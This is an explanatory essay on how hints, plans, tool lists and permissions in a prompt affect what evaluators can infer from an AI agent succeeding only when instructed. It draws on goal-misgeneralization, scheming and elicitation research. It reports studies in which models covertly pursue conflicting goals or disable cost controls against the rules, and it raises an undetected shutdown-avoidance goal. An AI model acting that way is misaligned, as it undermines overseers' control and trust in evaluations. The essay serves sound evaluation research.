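# Instructions and Demonstrations That Give an AI Agent Plans, Hints and Task Knowledge

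## What does it show when an agent does something only after being told to?

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out tasks of many steps, choosing each action in light of the results of earlier ones. Most current agents run on a language model, a neural network first trained to predict the next piece of text. Other software turns some of the model's text into actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and returns the results to the model as text. Researchers test both what agents can do and what they tend to do. They often run a test without asking for the behavior they are studying, then repeat it with an explicit instruction. If the agent shows the behavior only when told to, many researchers conclude that it was able to do so all along but not inclined to. Whether that conclusion is right depends a good deal on what the instruction contained.

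A prompt is the text a model receives before it acts. It may only describe a task, or it may also contain demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task with their solutions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which the prompt contains a few English sentences with their French translations, followed by a new English sentence, and the model continues with a French one. Developers can also use demonstrations as training data.

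After the text-prediction stage, developers usually train agents further by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and a score determines which behaviors become more likely. The score often depends only on the outcome. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) notes that many environments give only a success-or-failure signal, and only at the end. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), the model made 16 attempts at each training task, a second language model graded each final answer against an expert-written checklist, and the training algorithm adjusted the model toward the better-scoring attempts. Many different habits and aims could produce the same good scores, so the scores don't show exactly what the agent has learned.

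### Abilities and goals can carry over separately

Corecraft examines whether its model's gains transfer to tests the model had never trained on, which is a question about skills. One can also ask whether goals transfer, so that an agent that reliably reached some goal in training still pursues it in a new setting.

In the best-known experiment on this question, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the level. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random reachable places. The agents still got past the hazards, but they generally ignored the coin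 and went to the right-hand end.

They scored incompetence separately from pursuit of the wrong goal. An agent that died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end, counted as a failure of capability, which they measured on levels like those in training. An agent that missed the moved coin and reached the end counted as goal misgeneralization, their term for keeping one's abilities in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal. An agent running right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so as a baseline they also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see coins would collect one. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the standard way collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, only slightly more often than the baseline agent, which collected it in 55.50 percent.

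To find out what the agent was heading for, if not the coin, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, so "move right" describes its behavior better than "go to the wall". Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

They also proposed a formal test that compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were seeking some goal with how probable it would be under a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading reliably to the goal's old location was goal-seeking. It gave a probability of 0.0674 for the path of an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved.

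*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in a single agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner without difficulty and was penalized repeatedly.

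The effect also occurs without reinforcement learning. The same researchers gave a language model ten demonstrations of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, all with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asks the user for the missing values. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its arithmetic was fine, but it had learned from the demonstrations to ask a question first.

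In this literature, "goal" describes behavior. An agent pursues a goal if its actions in a setting amount to doing that task well, and Shah and colleagues say explicitly that this requires no inner representation or desire. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Otherwise the failure is one of ability. This condition matters somewhat even in CoinRun. In the 2023 follow-up, a trained agent jumps up and down indefinitely while the coin lies to its left. Perhaps it isn't drawn to coins, or perhaps it is bad at turning back because its training always rewarded going right.

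### The comparison of two runs

The question has become more important as developers train agents on wider collections of tasks. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists several rival predictions of what such training produces: an agent that pursues reward for its own sake, a set of context-specific patterns, or an agent with some almost arbitrary long-term goal. All of these are consistent with good training scores. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more varied training makes general reward-seeking more likely, though it calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic.

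Some experimental evidence suggests that goals outlast the training that instilled them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze-running agents to seek objects of a given shape and color. Most were trained in two stages with different targets. The agents were then offered pairs of objects they had not been trained to choose between. For about 90 percent of held-out pairs, a simple ranking of objects for each agent correctly predicted which one it would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. The agents are tiny, but commercial language models also go through several training stages, some of them meant to shape values.

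To find out whether a broadly trained language-model agent has a general goal, evaluators put it in an unfamiliar situation where the goal would show, and watch what it does. In this unprompted run, the agent has a prompt and a task, but nobody tells it to produce the behavior of interest. Often the behavior doesn't appear, and its absence is hard to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a lack of goal-directed behavior. The CoinRun agent at least showed that it could run and jump in the levels where it missed the coin. When an agent never touches a cheaper option or a shutdown control, evaluators can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the goal.

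Evaluators add an instructed run, in which they repeat the same situation but tell the agent to produce the behavior. They treat success in this run (instructed success) as evidence that the agent could have acted in the unprompted run. If it could have acted but didn't, they infer that its inaction reflects its goals.

An agent that succeeds only after being told what to do may already have had the ability. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) warned that a model's failure at a task in one setting is not reliable evidence that it lacks the skill, since rewording the request often brings consistent success. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives an early version of this argument. The researchers placed three solved problems before each new one. Codex wrote buggier code when the solutions contained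 subtle bugs than when they were correct, and adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Since Codex could evidently do better, the paper counted the difference as misalignment. Its definition of "capable" accepts success through prompting, but only where the technique "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". The argument depends on that condition, and a successful run does not by itself show that the prompt met it.

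Current work uses the same comparison on a larger scale. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios to study scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the agent's users want. They distinguish propensity, whether agents scheme voluntarily, from capability, whether they can scheme when instructed. Their propensity settings leave out the long-term goal or the strategic hints. Their capability settings supply the goal, the hints, or both. When an agent succeeds with both in the prompt, the result doesn't show which one was responsible. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) treats instructed success more cautiously. Its three models produced a kind of content in 80 to 87 percent of trials when explicitly prompted for it, and the paper uses this only as a supplementary check that the models had the relevant knowledge.

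Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, object that showing a model can do something when prompted does not settle whether it would choose to do it. They tested ten models on seven computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was against the rules in most versions. In one task, the model had to save a training run before a cost-control system ended it, and the shortcut was to disable the controls. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the ordinary version. Nobody had told the models to take the shortcut, so ignorance of it probably does not explain all of their restraint in the ordinary version, although blocking the official procedure also gives a model more reason to look for an alternative.

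An experiment can also be designed to remove the question of ability. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a safe tool and a harmful one, described both accurately, and told the agents that either would finish the job. An agent's choice between them is then some evidence of its inclination. But it does not show whether the agent would have found the harmful route unaided, which one needs to know to interpret an agent that did nothing.

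### An agent on the expensive queue

Suppose developers have trained an agent on many kinds of office work, scoring cheaper solutions higher. They want to know whether it now tries to keep costs low in general or has only learned separate cost-saving habits for the tasks it practiced. They give it a new task, a set of long computing jobs on a shared machine. The agent submits them all to an expensive queue and finishes them correctly. In a second run, the evaluators tell it to cut the cost, explain that the night queue is cheaper, and instruct it to save the job's state and then resubmit it. The agent does so, and the bill falls.

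Real computing centers have queues rather like this. On Derecho, a supercomputer of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, NCAR charges jobs in its "preempt" queue at 0.2 times the regular rate. More urgent work can interrupt these jobs, so the queue suits programs that can save their state and restart, as NCAR's *Job preemption with PBS* explains. NERSC, another American center, charges the full rate for the first two hours of such a job and a half or a quarter of it afterward, according to its *QOSes and Charges*, so a ninety-minute job would save nothing. Someone who badly wanted to save money could easily miss these discounts and their conditions.

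There are then two explanations of the first run. The agent may have known about the night queue, or could easily have found it, but did not care about lowering the cost. Or it may have cared but not known how, because it had not learned of the queue or did not think of moving a job by saving its state. In either case, the agent would use the expensive queue in the first run and succeed in the second, because the instruction supplied whichever was missing, the aim or the method.

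Evidence multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probability under one to its probability under the other. If both kinds of agent would carry out that instruction 95 times in 100 (an invented figure), the ratio is 1, and an evaluator who started at even odds stays there.

| Explanation of the first run | Told the aim, the queue and the steps | Told only to cut the cost |
|---|---|---|
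| Knows how, does not pursue low cost | Succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| Pursues low cost, does not know how | Succeeds | Fails, unless it finds the method |
| Cannot save and resubmit a job at all | Fails | Fails by this method |

The instructed run rules out the explanation in the bottom row, because an agent that garbled the saved file or lacked permission to resubmit would have failed even when given the steps. But evaluators who also conclude that the agent has no general aim of saving money could be wrong, since it may have one that a better-informed successor would act on. If the aim were something like avoiding shutdown, their report would be falsely reassuring.

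The record of a run can sometimes show whether an agent was ignorant or indifferent when the comparison cannot. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked models to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly, and told them that repeated measurements would help. They scored goal-directedness as the agent's gain over random play, divided by the gain it would have made if it had fully used its abilities, which they estimated from separate subtasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when building a tower than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but didn't. It plainly knew the method, though the researchers caution that in other cases a poor result could come from failing to see how the subtasks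 fit together. If the queue agent had listed the night queue with its price and passed over it, the case for indifference would be much stronger. If it had searched for a cheaper queue and found none, ignorance would be the better guess. Without such a record, the evaluators have only an instruction in which three words state the aim and the rest explain how to achieve it.

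## What can an instruction contain besides the goal?

A goal-only instruction states the end state the evaluators want, the limits on how the agent may reach it, and how they will judge success. Anything else in the prompt that helps the agent reach the goal is a hint. One can test a clause by removing it. If a grader with only the remaining text and the results could still decide whether the agent succeeded, the clause was a hint.

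A prompt for the queue task could contain at least ten kinds of content:

| Content | Example | Could one state the goal without it? |
|---|---|---|
| End state | "All the jobs have finished with correct output" | No |
| Permission | "You may cancel and resubmit your own jobs" | Partly. Limits belong to the goal, but naming an action also suggests it |
| News that a solution exists | "There is a cheaper way to run these" | Yes |
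| Attainable score | "Another team got the bill down to $40" | Yes, unless $40 is itself the requirement |
| List of options | "Choose the standard, night or urgent queue" | Yes, unless other choices are off limits |
| Tool | "Use the scheduler's hold command" | Yes |
| Subgoals | "Get a saved copy of each job's state" | Yes |
| Order | "Save before you cancel" | Yes |
| Facts and locations | "The price list is in the admin folder" | Yes, except for where the output must go |
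| When to stop | "Try at least five approaches before you finish" | Yes, though a spending limit belongs to the goal |

Real prompts usually mix these kinds of content. "Save the job's state before you cancel it" contains two subgoals and their order, and it strongly implies that the agent may cancel jobs. A subgoal decomposition divides a task into intermediate aims like these. Evaluators can provide the subgoals without their order, which still tells the agent the parts of the task.

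Facts and locations are the most obvious help an instruction can contain, and security researchers have measured their effect by supplying them in graded amounts. It is easier to overlook a clause that gives no method, or a list of tools, which people rarely think of as part of the instruction.

### The queue instruction, clause by clause

The evaluators' instruction to the queue agent might read: "Cut the cost of these jobs. The night queue is cheaper. Save each job's state, then resubmit it there."

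"Cut the cost of these jobs" is underspecified, meaning that it does not determine what counts as success. An agent could cut the cost by canceling half the jobs or by saving a cent. The hints hide this problem because an agent that follows the steps will do what the evaluators had in mind anyway.

"The night queue is cheaper" is a fact, and probably the most valuable part of the prompt. The agent learns from it that prices differ between queues and which queue is cheaper. But the agent may also stop searching too early, because once it has an answer, it has little reason to check whether requesting fewer processors would save more.

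"Save each job's state" names a subgoal the agent might never have thought of, since saving a file doesn't lower the bill by itself. Saving only makes sense as preparation for interrupting a running job, so the clause also gives the agent that idea. "Then" supplies the order, which is probably the smallest hint, because an agent that knew both steps could easily work out that resubmitting first would lose the work.

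"Resubmit it there" is both a second subgoal and a permission. In the first run, the agent may have considered moving the jobs but held back because nobody had said it could interrupt them. The reason would then have been caution, rather than ignorance of the method or indifference to the bill.

A goal-only version could read:

> Finish all these jobs by 8 a.m. on Friday, with correct output, at the lowest total charge to the project's account. You may do anything the account has permission to do, as long as you do not affect other users' jobs. We will check the output files and the total charge.

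This is longer than the original because the goal now has to convey what the hints did. It doesn't mention a queue or saved state, and the permission is general, so it doesn't single out any action. Asking for the lowest charge also avoids setting a target such as "at least 30 percent less", which would have told the agent that 30 percent was possible. The instruction still gives some help, since the phrase "total charge" suggests that the charge can vary and the deadline shows that the jobs can wait.

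### News that a solution exists

Telling an agent that a good solution exists can change its results considerably, even though it gives the agent no method. The best measurement of this comes from *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (2026), by Fulcrum Research, a group that studies agents working on long tasks. In its task, an agent has to find out what a hidden judge rewards in poetry. The agent writes guidelines, a second model writes poems from them, and a third model scores the poems against a rubric that the agent never sees. The agent can revise its guidelines repeatedly, but it gets only a fixed number of scores. Fulcrum then tests the final guidelines on held-out topics. It normalizes the results so that 0 is the score of poems written without guidance and 1 is the score when the writing model can see the rubric.

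A follow-up study, Fulcrum's *Agents are under-elicited* (2026), tried three additions to the agent's prompt. The first, the learnability prompt, told the agent that it could learn the task from the scores, that some guidelines would average close to a perfect score (around 9 on the judge's scale), and that a score of 4 was far from the best. The second gave search advice: keep trying qualitatively different hypotheses, compare high- and low-scoring poems, run controlled comparisons and check promising discoveries. The third combined the two.

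Fulcrum attributes a substantial gain to the learnability prompt and claims no separate gain for the search advice. With GPT-5.5 as the agent and an allowance of 1,000 scores, the learnability text alone raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412. The researchers used a prompt combining the two for most of their experiments with Claude Opus 4.6, and it consistently improved results without making the agent use more scores. At an allowance of 10,000, agents with the combined prompt used fewer scores than agents without it but generated about 1.3 times as much text, so they seem to have analyzed each score more. The study's largest result, a rise from 0.47 to 0.85 at the same allowance, can't be attributed to the prompt alone, because the researchers also changed the surrounding software to replace the agent with a fresh copy each time it submitted.

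The learnability text contains nothing about poetry or the contents of the rubric, so the agents found the better guidelines themselves. An evaluator testing only whether an agent can do this kind of search can accept such a hint more readily than a named method. The hint is a problem for an evaluator who wants to know what the agent could have done unprompted. Without being told that 4 is a poor score, an agent may stop there because it reasonably believes it can't score much higher.

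The text also combines a statement that a solution exists, an attainable score and an implication that the agent should not stop at 4. Fulcrum did not test these separately. Encouragement without information seems to help less, though. The researchers also tried a long addition that told the agent to really try and explained what trying meant, without referring to the task, and it did not help. They mention this only in a note on methods that might have worked with more effort.

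They also tested direct instructions about when to stop. In one setup, the software saved each submission and told the agent to keep working. In 13 of 15 such runs at the 10,000 allowance, the agent eventually said it had run out of ideas or already had the best answer, and it stopped requesting scores with more than half of its allowance left on average. In another setup, the agent learned that the final test would open only after it had used 95 percent of the allowance. Agents reached that mark partly by rescoring very large batches of guidelines they already had, and gained little from it. Instructions about stopping can evidently change how long an agent runs without helping it use the time well.

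A hint that something exists can also change what the agent takes its task to be. Mouzouni (2026), in *Invitations to Search*, found that a sentence suggesting "hidden clues" made some models more likely to look for things outside their stated task. Mouzouni attributes this to the invitation to search rather than the game-like framing around it.

### Lists of options

An instruction can include a list of possible answers, which tells the agent what the possibilities are as well as how to format its answer. In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) gave eight models 400 short records of agent runs and asked what, if anything, had gone wrong in each. One version of the prompt listed the possible errors, such as a wrong tool, a wrong argument, a missed constraint or a misread observation, and included a label for runs without an error. The other version asked the model to describe the failure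 in its own words. The models agreed with the reference labels in 69 to 95 percent of cases with the list and 54 to 62 percent without it. Individual models' agreement was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower without the list.

The labels listed the kinds of error to look for, so a model could check for each one. They also indicated which of several true descriptions the graders wanted. Suppose an agent misreads a contact list and emails the wrong person. "It misread the list" and "it entered the wrong address" are both correct, but only one matches the reference label. A model could diagnose the failure correctly and still lose the point by choosing the other description.

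Some of the drop probably comes from losing this second kind of help. To score the free descriptions, Mazaheri and Mazaheri matched them to the labels by keyword and had another model sort the rest. They estimate that this process misfiled 3 to 5 percent of the answers, but they had no people check it. Both versions of the prompt also asked for the step where the run went wrong. When answers within one step of the reference are accepted, removing the list lowered no model's score by more than 10 points, and three of the eight models did slightly better without it. The test is lenient and the records are short, but the result suggests that the models often found roughly the right place and then named the error differently.

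In another 684 items from the study, models had to decide what an agent should do next: act, ask the user, refuse, stop, seek confirmation or recover from an error. Removing these six labels and their definitions lowered average accuracy by only about 4 points for the four commercial models and 6 for the four open-weight ones. The drop was probably this small because the prompt without labels still gave models most of the options. It asked for one of six action types, including a tool call, a question to the user and a refusal message. Evaluators who remove a hint from the instructions need to check whether the answer format repeats it. All the items and reference labels in the study came from a single model, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between the two experiments.

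### The choice of tools

A short list of tools can reveal the method to an agent, though evaluators often treat tools as part of the setup and not as part of the instruction. Giving the queue agent two tools, one for saving a job's state and one for changing its queue, tells it nearly the whole method.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MCPVerse*, compared short and long lists directly. They wrote 250 tasks, such as looking up flights or editing files, and ran them with real tools under three conditions. In the first, the agent had only the minimal set that the task's writer had marked as necessary. In the second, it had the combined sets for all the tasks, more than 220 tools, and in the third, more than 550. The success rates for four of the models, in percent, were:

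| Model | Needed tools only | Over 220 tools | Over 550 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 46.8 | 32.2 | list too long |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.3 | 62.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.0 | 59.1 | list too long |

DeepSeek-V3 succeeded nearly a third less often when it had to choose the tools itself, as one would expect if the short list was a hint. Claude 4 Sonnet did no worse with 220 tools, and the other two models improved. A longer list can help because it contains more routes to the goal. In one task, Claude 4 Sonnet had only the needed tools, supplied a login value of the wrong type, got an error and gave up. With the longer list, it made the same mistake but switched to a general tool for fetching data and finished the task. The short list pointed to one route but also removed the alternatives.

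The descriptions of the 220 tools also take up about 44,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, so a model may do worse with them because the prompt is long rather than because it has lost a hint. The results for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Kimi K2 are even harder to interpret. Their interfaces capped the number of tools, so the researchers pasted the longer list into the prompt as ordinary text. When they gave Claude 4 Sonnet its tools as text, its success rate fell from 62.3 to 35.6 percent even when the list contained only the needed tools.

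*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 47 tasks whose instructions name no tools and give no explicit hints, and added irrelevant tools until the list exceeded 300. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse with the added tools, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 were largely unaffected. A list of exactly the right tools may therefore help newer models less than it helped older ones.

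Such a list is a hint because somebody who knew the solution wrote it. Li and colleagues also tried shortlists that a program chose by comparing tool descriptions with the wording of the task. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 55.3 percent of tasks with every tool available, 27.7 percent with the 60 closest matches and 13.5 percent with the 30 closest. In one of the simulated applications, sending a message can require the agent to speed up the network connection, look up the recipient's ID and lift a block on the contact. A request to send a message suggests none of these steps, so a program that matches wording can easily leave out the tools for them, while a person who has already solved the task would include them.

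A tool list can also reveal the order of the steps. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) includes "premature" tools in its test collection, such as one that updates a calendar event, offered before the agent has the event's identifier. If the software hides each tool until the agent can use it, the order in which the tools appear amounts to a plan.

Tools can also mislead a model. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on 500 questions, with and without a related tool that they did not need. Adding the tool reduced the share of questions they answered from 98.2 to 63.5 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share fell from 99.4 to 23.4 percent, but it called the tool in only 7.8 percent of trials, so using the tool can't explain most of the decline. The model may have taken the tool's presence as a sign that it should not answer from its own knowledge.

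Even with suitable tools, an agent may not recognize what kind of problem it has. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) compares four designs of an agent that helps simulated decision-makers choose a school schedule. The success rate rose from 31.4 percent for the simplest design to 54.8 percent as the researchers added problem-specific prompts, structured tools and a step that translated the solver's output accurately. The translation step accounts for only 4.6 points of that gain. The paper notes that without guidance specific to optimization, the model may not formulate an optimization problem at all. Calling the queue task "a scheduling problem" in the prompt could give similar help.

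### Clauses that are goal and hint at once

Crossing out clauses works poorly for something like a deadline, which can be part of the goal and also help the agent plan. In the queue task, the grader needs to know that the jobs must finish by Friday morning. The agent also learns from this clause that the jobs need not finish tonight, which is the main condition for using a cheap queue where other work can interrupt them. A deadline one hour away would instead rule out that queue before the agent tried it.

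Some file paths are part of the goal, and others only help the agent reach it. The grading script for one *MCPVerse* task looks in a given folder for alpha.txt and beta.txt and checks the text in each. An agent that wrote the right text under other names would fail, so it needs those names to know what counts as success. The path to a price list isn't part of the goal, because the grading script doesn't use it. An output path can also be a hint if there is useful information in the same place. Telling the queue agent to put its results beside last month's would lead it to last month's job scripts, which might show the night queue in use.

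Limits on side effects also serve as both part of the goal and a hint about how to reach it. Li and colleagues count a run as correct only if the agent makes every required change and no others. In one of their shopping tasks, the cart already held a banana, and the agent added the new items and went to the checkout without looking at what was already in it. Adding "and nothing else" to the instruction would state a limit that the grader already enforces, and it would also prompt the agent to check the cart.

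Whether a target number is only part of the goal depends on where it came from. "Bring the bill under $40" is part of the goal if the project has $40 left. If the evaluators got the figure by running the night-queue solution themselves, it also reveals that a solution exists, much like the 9 in Fulcrum's learnability prompt. The agent reads the same sentence in both cases and may be equally encouraged by it. Evaluators can't delete such a clause when it states a real requirement, because the task would then be underspecified, but they can record what else it revealed and allow for that help when they interpret a success.

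## If an agent succeeds when told how, could it have succeeded alone?

Whether an agent's success with instructions shows that it could have acted in the unprompted run depends on what "could have" means. AI researchers noticed early on that the phrase can mean several things.

Suppose a woman can turn the dial of a locked safe precisely but doesn't know the combination. In one sense she can open the safe, because she is physically able to make the turns that would open it. In the sense that matters to her, she can't, because she doesn't know which turns to make. If someone reads her the combination and she opens the safe, her success shows that she could already turn the dial well enough, but not that she could have opened the safe before she was told. The combination gave her a new ability to open the safe at will.

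In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) used a combination safe as an example while designing a program that would choose its actions by proving that they lead to its goal. If a safe opens with a key, anyone who is at the safe and has a key that fits can open it. A combination isn't an object, so the rule for a combination safe is only that it opens for whoever dials the combination. From that rule alone, the program would conclude that anyone at the safe can open it. McCarthy and Hayes therefore called a strategy feasible for a person only if that person has the knowledge it requires. "Dial the combination" is infeasible for someone who doesn't know it, but "Dial what you think the combination is" is feasible for anyone with an idea of it, and works if the idea is right.

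The computer scientist Robert Moore later built a formal theory of such cases. His *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1977) combined a logic of knowledge with a logic of actions. *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action* (1985) gave the general requirement that an agent considering a plan must ask whether it has all the information needed to carry it out, as well as whether the physical conditions hold.

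An agent can sometimes get the missing information itself. In another of McCarthy and Hayes's examples, a person who doesn't know a telephone number can look it up in the telephone book and then dial it. An agent that has never heard of the night queue but can read a price list is in the same position, so its ignorance at the start of a run doesn't mean it can't succeed alone.

Even the woman at the safe has an option of this kind, since she can try every combination. The combination in McCarthy and Hayes's example has five digits, so trying all 100,000 possibilities at ten seconds each would take her at most about eleven and a half days. She can open the safe alone in two weeks, but almost certainly not in an hour. An agent's unaided ability is therefore what it can achieve when told only the goal, within a stated limit on attempts and computation. Some hints only save an agent a search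 it could have completed within that limit, and a later section discusses them.

McCarthy and Hayes also listed three possible meanings of "can" for a computer program. In the weakest, a subprogram exists that would achieve the goal if it were in memory and the computer ran it, whether or not the program knows of it. A stronger meaning adds that the program has enough information to check a proof that the subprogram would work. In the strongest, the program's standard problem-solving procedure would find the subprogram once the program took on the goal.

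When the instructions supply every step, a successful run shows little more than the weakest of these, but concluding that the agent could have succeeded alone requires the strongest. McCarthy and Hayes described a "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", that checks the proof steps an experimenter gives it and acts once it has accepted them, without looking for strategies itself. Evaluators who write out the whole plan are testing an agent in roughly this role.

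McCarthy and Hayes accepted more than one meaning of "can". A man who doesn't know the President's secret telephone number can't dial it in one sense, but in another sense he can, because he could dial those digits if somebody gave them to him. Each sense is useful for some purpose, but an evaluation is misleading if it establishes that an agent can succeed in one sense and reports that it can in the other.

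### Children who use a strategy only after somebody teaches it

Developmental psychologists had a similar problem with children's memory. Older children remember more than younger ones, and early researchers attributed this to young children's smaller capacity. *Skills, Plans, and Self-Regulation* (Brown and DeLoache, 1977) calls this explanation a restatement of the data. In the 1960s, John Flavell proposed that young children often do badly because they don't use helpful strategies, such as repeating the names of things they have to remember.

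Flavell distinguished two reasons a child might perform poorly without instruction. A child with a production deficiency doesn't use a suitable strategy unprompted, but can use it and does better after being taught. A child with a mediational deficiency doesn't do better when using the strategy, whether unprompted or under instruction. Psychologists tell the two apart by teaching the strategy and seeing whether performance rises. Evaluators make the same comparison when they follow an unprompted run with an instructed one.

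Flavell, Beach and Chinsky published the best-known study of this kind in 1966. They showed 60 children seven pictures, pointed to several in order, and asked the children to point to the same ones in the same order. On some trials, the children first had to wait 15 seconds wearing a toy space helmet with the visor down, so they couldn't see that an experimenter trained in lip-reading was watching their mouths for the pictures' names. Nobody required, encouraged or forbade speech. In 1967, Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell extended the work to 89 children and studied induced as well as spontaneous rehearsal.

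More than fifty years later, Elliott, Morey and colleagues (2021), in *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)*, repeated the 1966 study in 17 laboratories with 977 children. The percentages of children who named pictures on at least one trial were:

| Age | 1966 study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 76 |
| 6 | not tested | 89 |
| 7 | 60 | 93 |
| 10 | 85 | 94 |

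The replication confirmed that five-year-olds name the pictures less often than seven-year-olds, but it found that most five-year-olds do it sometimes. The researchers aren't certain why their figure is so much higher than the one from 1966. They suggest that more children now attend preschool, or that children feel freer to speak in front of adults. They also gave each child 16 trials in which to speak unprompted, compared with six in 1966. Similarly, an evaluator who gives an agent only a handful of unprompted runs could wrongly conclude that it doesn't do something.

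At the end of the session, the children did the task again, this time with instructions to name each picture aloud as it was shown and again as they recalled it. Nobody told them to speak during the wait in between, but the share of five-year-olds who did so rose from 39 to 61 percent. Recall also improved, though by age ten the instruction made little difference. Practice probably doesn't explain the gain, even though this version always came last, because in the earlier tasks children under ten had tended to do slightly worse on the second than on the first. *Inducing subvocalization in preschool children*, a thesis on still younger children, similarly found that they recalled more when encouraged to rehearse during a pause.

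So naming helps young children who are told to do it, as the idea of a production deficiency predicts. What they could do before they were told is less clear. A five-year-old who can say "apple" and "comb" has all the skills needed to name the pictures. But to remember the longer list, the child also needs the idea of using those words to help memory, and the instruction supplied that idea. The child is a little like the woman at the safe, except that most children get the idea by themselves within a year or two.

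Brown and DeLoache had a more basic objection, that experiments of this type can't show what children who don't rehearse are doing instead. The researcher just calls such a child a "nonproducer", and that label can hide what the child is doing. In the replication, for example, 12 of the 14 ten-year-olds who never visibly spoke reported afterward that they had been using words in their heads.

They also doubted that the training changed much. At best, the children made lasting gains on the task they had practiced, with little sign of improvement on similar ones. Success after instruction is therefore evidence about that task with that instruction, but not much evidence about how the child would approach the next task.

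They recommended the psychologist Robert Siegler's work with a balance scale as a better model. The scale has four evenly spaced pegs on each side, and the child predicts which side will go down. Siegler found that children follow one of four rules. The simplest considers only the number of weights. The second also considers distance from the center, but only if the weights are equal. Children using the third rule always consider both but guess when they conflict, and those using the fourth multiply weight by distance. Siegler chose problems on which the rules lead to different answers, so that a wrong answer shows how the child was thinking. For example, if there are two weights on the nearest peg on the left and two on the farthest peg on the right, a child who only counts weights will predict that the scale balances.

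Siegler could also predict what kind of help would work. Practice with problems about distance, one step beyond what they knew, helped both five- and eight-year-olds who only counted weights. Practice with problems where weight and distance conflict helped only the eight-year-olds. The five-year-olds weren't taking in the distances, and after Siegler taught them to notice distance, they got some benefit from the harder problems too.

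Evaluators could design agent tests in the same way. They might keep the original queue task and add two versions that also don't tell the agent what to do. One would show the prices on the submission form, and the other would make the agent search for them. An agent that ignores cost would tend to use the expensive queue in all three. An agent that considers cost but didn't have the prices would switch as soon as it saw them. If an agent chose the cheaper queue for new jobs but left running jobs where they were, it probably missed the option of saving their state.

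### Three accounts of what an AI system is able to do

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, observe that capability evaluation has attracted regulators and government grants, and they try to clarify what it means for a model to have a capability. Researchers who run these evaluations have mostly adopted working definitions. Three of these definitions are relevant to whether success with instructions shows a capability, and they lead to different conclusions about the safe.

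Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task if someone can tune it to do the task well quickly, compared with teaching it from scratch. Tuning can mean rewording the prompt or training the model further on a small amount of data. They describe the definition as provisional, but they need something like it, because goal misgeneralization makes sense only if a model can have abilities it isn't showing. There is good reason to think that quick tuning mostly reveals such abilities. A skill that takes millions of training examples to learn can't come from a ten-line prompt, so if the prompt is enough, the model must already have had most of the skill. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for prompting, tooling or training meant to bring out an ability the model already has.

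The definition suits many of Shah and colleagues' cases. In one, an agent in a grid world collects apples for reward and shields to protect itself from monsters. They trained it in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and then let it run for 200 steps. Later in the longer run, the monsters were often all gone and shields were useless, but the agent kept collecting them at the expense of apples. It still picked up some apples, so it clearly knew how to. A little extra training would only have to change how it chose between two skills it had already shown.

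The definition limits the amount of tuning but not what the tuning contains. A robot that can turn a dial would therefore count as capable of opening the safe, because one short line in its prompt could give it the five-digit combination.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability more strictly, but its definition still allows the prompt to supply the answer. It requires good average performance across many prompts, and performance must survive small changes in wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Testing many wordings guards against a prompt that works by luck, but the robot will still open the safe if every wording tells it that the combination is 34125.

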